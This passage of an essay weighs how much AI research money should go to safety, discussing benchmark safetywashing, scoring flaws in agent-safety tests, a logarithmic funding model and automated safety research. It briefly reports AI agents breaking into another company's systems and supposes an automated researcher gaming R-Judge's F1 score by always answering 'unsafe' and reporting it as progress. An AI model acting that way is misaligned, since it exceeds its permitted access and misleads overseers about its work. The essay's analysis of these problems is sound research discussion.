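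He also argued that the average piece of AI research does almost nothing for long-term safety, because it speeds up the dangers along with the solutions. Suppose dangerous systems are 10 years away and the methods for controlling them are 12 years away. If all AI research becomes 20% faster, the systems arrive after 8.3 years and the methods after 10, still 1.7 years too late. If only the safety research becomes 20% faster, both arrive after 10 years.

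This is the best reason to give safety a share of its own, though it assumes that safety research can speed up independently. Some of it can't, because researchers need capable models to study. Christiano also saw a lot of overlap. He was enthusiastic about Kohli's team's work on testing and verification, which he thought mattered in both the short and long term.

Companies also neglect some harms that are already happening. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes issues in the use of AI, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, and copyright. They think companies have economic and reputational reasons to play down problems with their products. Character.ai, for instance, faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots were addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A company in that position could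 create evidence against itself by studying how addictive its product is.

However, commercial incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because universities do not sell chatbots and only 6% of their papers dealt with these matters. Strauss and colleagues also blame a lack of data, since only the companies have full records of how people use their systems and how those systems fail. A larger grant to a university would produce little research on these harms unless the researchers also got access to those records.

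Companies' incentives may improve as customers give AI systems more important work. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, sees some truth in this, but he argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 post on Windows on Theory, that markets will adapt too slowly. Airlines have always had strong reasons to avoid crashes, and modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Yet deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, and Barak doesn't think AI developers have that long.

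### Safetywashing

If funders reserve money for safety, researchers and companies have a reason to call more of their work safety research. Safetywashing, or passing off other work as safety research, is easiest when a measure of safety goes up whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how many common safety benchmarks, or standard tests, behave this way.

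They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They combined these into one capability score, weighting the tests to separate the models as much as possible. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 100% if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

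| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of very capable systems | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Fair decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
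| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between the capability tests themselves was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model.

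Their clearest example is about calibration, which means being right as often as one's stated confidence implies. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared error of a model's probabilities. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 95% of the time and always reports 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But if the score is based on whether each answer is right, their Brier scores are

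*0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24* and *0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475*.

A lower Brier score is better, so the second model appears to be five times better at judging its own uncertainty, although it is only more accurate. Among the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that would remain as models improve. This is sensible advice for spending money set aside for safety, since a property that improves anyway probably doesn't need it. But a correlation between models does not show why they differ. The companies with the most capable models may also have done the most safety training, so their high scores may be partly a result of that training. Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research. That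 claim goes well beyond their evidence, because they tested popular benchmarks and not the theory's predictions about more advanced systems.

Later research partly supports them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. They found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other tests of the same supposed property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. Tests of refusal and over-refusal were an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, and general capability did not explain this.

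One widely used bias test, BBQ, includes a question about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. The model has to say who is strong, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

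Desai and colleagues also compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that how a test was scored mattered more than what it was meant to measure. Tests that used a language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly, whatever the subject. Some of the correlations in both studies may therefore come from how the tests were scored.

Tests of AI agents have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four of them using up to 22 models. One, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model finds with how many of its warnings are correct. If a fraction *π* of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

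*F1 = 2π / (1 + π)*.

A program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69 on R-Judge, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

Whether R-Judge tracks capability also depends on how it is scored. The correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 for average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for accuracy on safe records alone. Wang and colleagues also found that the correlation between two of the safety tests was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. Ren and colleagues used more than 18 models, but their individual percentages still warrant some caution.

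A model can also score well on a safety test because it is incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models in the full comparison, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks. The score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so it does not distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the opposite case, in which GPT-5 counts as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

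These results make it harder to enforce a fixed share of money for safety. A company that had to spend a third of its research budget on safety could reach the target most cheaply by relabelling ordinary product research. If half of that third were relabelled work, the true share would be a sixth. Ren and colleagues want researchers who create new safety tests to report how closely the scores correlate with capability, which would help. But a funder should not exclude all research that also makes models more capable, since some of it prevents serious harm. It is more useful to ask whether the company would have done the work without the money.

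### Who checks the results

More research is also less valuable if nobody checks it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment needs higher standards of evidence than most AI research, because researchers have to show that a disastrous failure will not happen. He proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, and supports it with a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

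Ten papers are very few. If 20% of all alignment papers contained such a check, a random sample of ten would still have an 11% chance of including none (0.8¹⁰). Navaie gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 27.8%. When a sample of *n* papers contains no positive cases, the upper limit of this kind of interval is

*3.84 / (n + 3.84)*.

With 30 papers, the minimum for his full study, finding no checks would lower the limit to about 11%.

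The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in classifying the papers, which Navaie did alone. A second person will help with the full study. A more basic problem with his measure is that other teams usually replicate a result after its publication, so the original paper can hardly cite the replication. He would learn more by searching for later papers that tested the same claims. He also did not apply the measure to other AI papers, so the pilot cannot show that alignment research is worse than the rest of the field. Given these limits, the pilot is little more than a reason to do the larger study.

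Even so, funders could reasonably spend part of any increase on replication. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between the two kinds of safety in seven models, but it disappeared when 11 more models were added. A funder who had acted on the seven-model result could have paid for unnecessary research.

### A simple model of the best share

To choose a share, one has to compare the value of more safety research with the value of more research on everything else. A simple way to do this is to assume that each doubling of effort in a field adds the same amount of value as the doubling before it. The returns then follow a logarithm. If safety gets a share *s* of the effort, the total value is

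*V = w₁ ln(s) + w₂ ln(1 − s)*,

plus a constant that depends on the size of the budget. The weights *w₁* and *w₂* measure how valuable a doubling would be in safety and in the rest of AI research. At the best share, the next dollar is equally valuable in both, so

*w₁ / s = w₂ / (1 − s)*, which gives *s = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)*.

The best share for safety is therefore its weight divided by the total weight. The same rule works for any number of fields and any size of budget.

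| Safety's share | Weight of safety compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| 3%, about the broad share of all AI articles | 1 to 32 |
| 8.3%, the narrow share at three conferences so far in 2026 | 1 to 11 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 |
| 33.3%, the share Bengio and colleagues ask for | 1 to 2 |

The first two figures are shares of papers and the last is a share of money, so the comparison is rough. In this model, someone who wants a third for safety thinks doubling safety research would be half as valuable as doubling all other AI research. Someone who is satisfied with 8.3% thinks it would be one eleventh as valuable. Neither view is absurd, and like the expected-value argument, both depend on uncertain estimates of risk and of what research can achieve.

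The model also shows how much a mistake would cost. Choosing the wrong share wastes some of the benefit, and the loss is equivalent to a certain cut in the whole research budget:

| Share chosen | Loss if 8.3% is right | Loss if 33.3% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | none | 22% of the budget |
| 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 33.3% | 16% | none |

A person who cannot decide between the two views would do fairly well with a share of about a fifth. If both views are equally likely, the best share is the average of 8.3% and 33.3%, or 20.8%. Getting the share exactly right matters little, because moderate errors do little harm.

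These results depend on the assumption that value grows with the logarithm of effort. If it grew with the square root instead, weights of 1 to 2 would give safety 20% rather than a third. A logarithm also makes the first dollar in any field infinitely valuable, so every field gets some funding under the model. A critic who thinks research on loss of control is useless would rightly object that this builds the answer into the model.

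In the model, safety and other research are also separate, though Kohli argues that each improves the other. Christiano's point about timing raises another problem, because some capability research may bring danger closer and so be worth less than it seems. The model also leaves out deadlines, though a method that arrives a year after people need it may be worth nothing, even if it cost as much as one that arrived in time.

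The best share for an individual funder can differ from the best share for the whole field. Suppose AI research costs $100 billion a year and $20 billion of it should go to safety. Companies control $80 billion and spend $4 billion of it on safety. Public and charitable funders, with the other $20 billion, should then spend $16 billion, or 80% of their money, on safety. If they spent only 20% of their money on it, they would add $4 billion and bring the total to $8 billion, less than half of what was needed. They should spend less than $16 billion, however, if companies would respond by cutting their own $4 billion.

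### AI that does safety research

AI may soon do much of the research, which could make a larger human workforce less useful. Chan and colleagues reported that AI has already beaten human experts on one safety research problem. Some people hope to build an expert AI researcher first, then have it solve alignment before anyone deploys more dangerous systems.

Barak doubted this plan in January 2025, although he expected AI to reach roughly human-level technical ability within two to four years. His first objection was that powerful agents would already be in wide use by the time a superhuman safety researcher existed, because AI systems improve unevenly and many companies build them. Events since then fit his prediction fairly well. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while AI was still doing only part of the research at the leading companies.

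His second objection was that no single discovery would make AI safe. He expected safety to need many layers of protection, as computer security does, some of which take years to put in place. In 1996, researchers discovered weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that files have not changed. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020. A better method discovered by an AI would not have helped those systems until somebody installed it.

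One good result on one problem does not answer either objection, but it makes Barak's broader prediction, that AI would greatly increase safety researchers' productivity, more plausible. AI probably helps most where a researcher can score the results automatically, such as finding attacks that get past a chatbot's defences. It will help less where the score itself is faulty. For example, an automated researcher told to maximise F1 on R-Judge might find that always answering "unsafe" scores fairly well and mistakenly report this as progress.

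People would therefore still have to check the work. Suppose that experiments take up 80% of the time on a safety project and checking takes up 20%. If AI does the experiments a hundred times faster, the project takes 20.8% of its former time. Nearly all of that is checking, so making the AI even faster would hardly help. But an additional person could now complete nearly five times as many projects as before, so automation would strengthen the argument for hiring more people, as long as they could do the checking. If AI also became able to check the work reliably, computing power would matter more than staff.

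Barak wants developers to always devote a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and repairs, though he gives no figure. This would prevent AI from speeding up capability research while safety research was put off. Such a commitment would need clearer terms than OpenAI's 20% pledge.

Whom to hire also depends on how soon AI automates research. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate on alignment in 2026 will finish in 2031. If Chan and colleagues' tentative extrapolation is right, AI could be carrying out months-long research projects about three years before then. Hiring experienced security engineers and statisticians is less risky, because they could start checking results and building monitoring systems within months.
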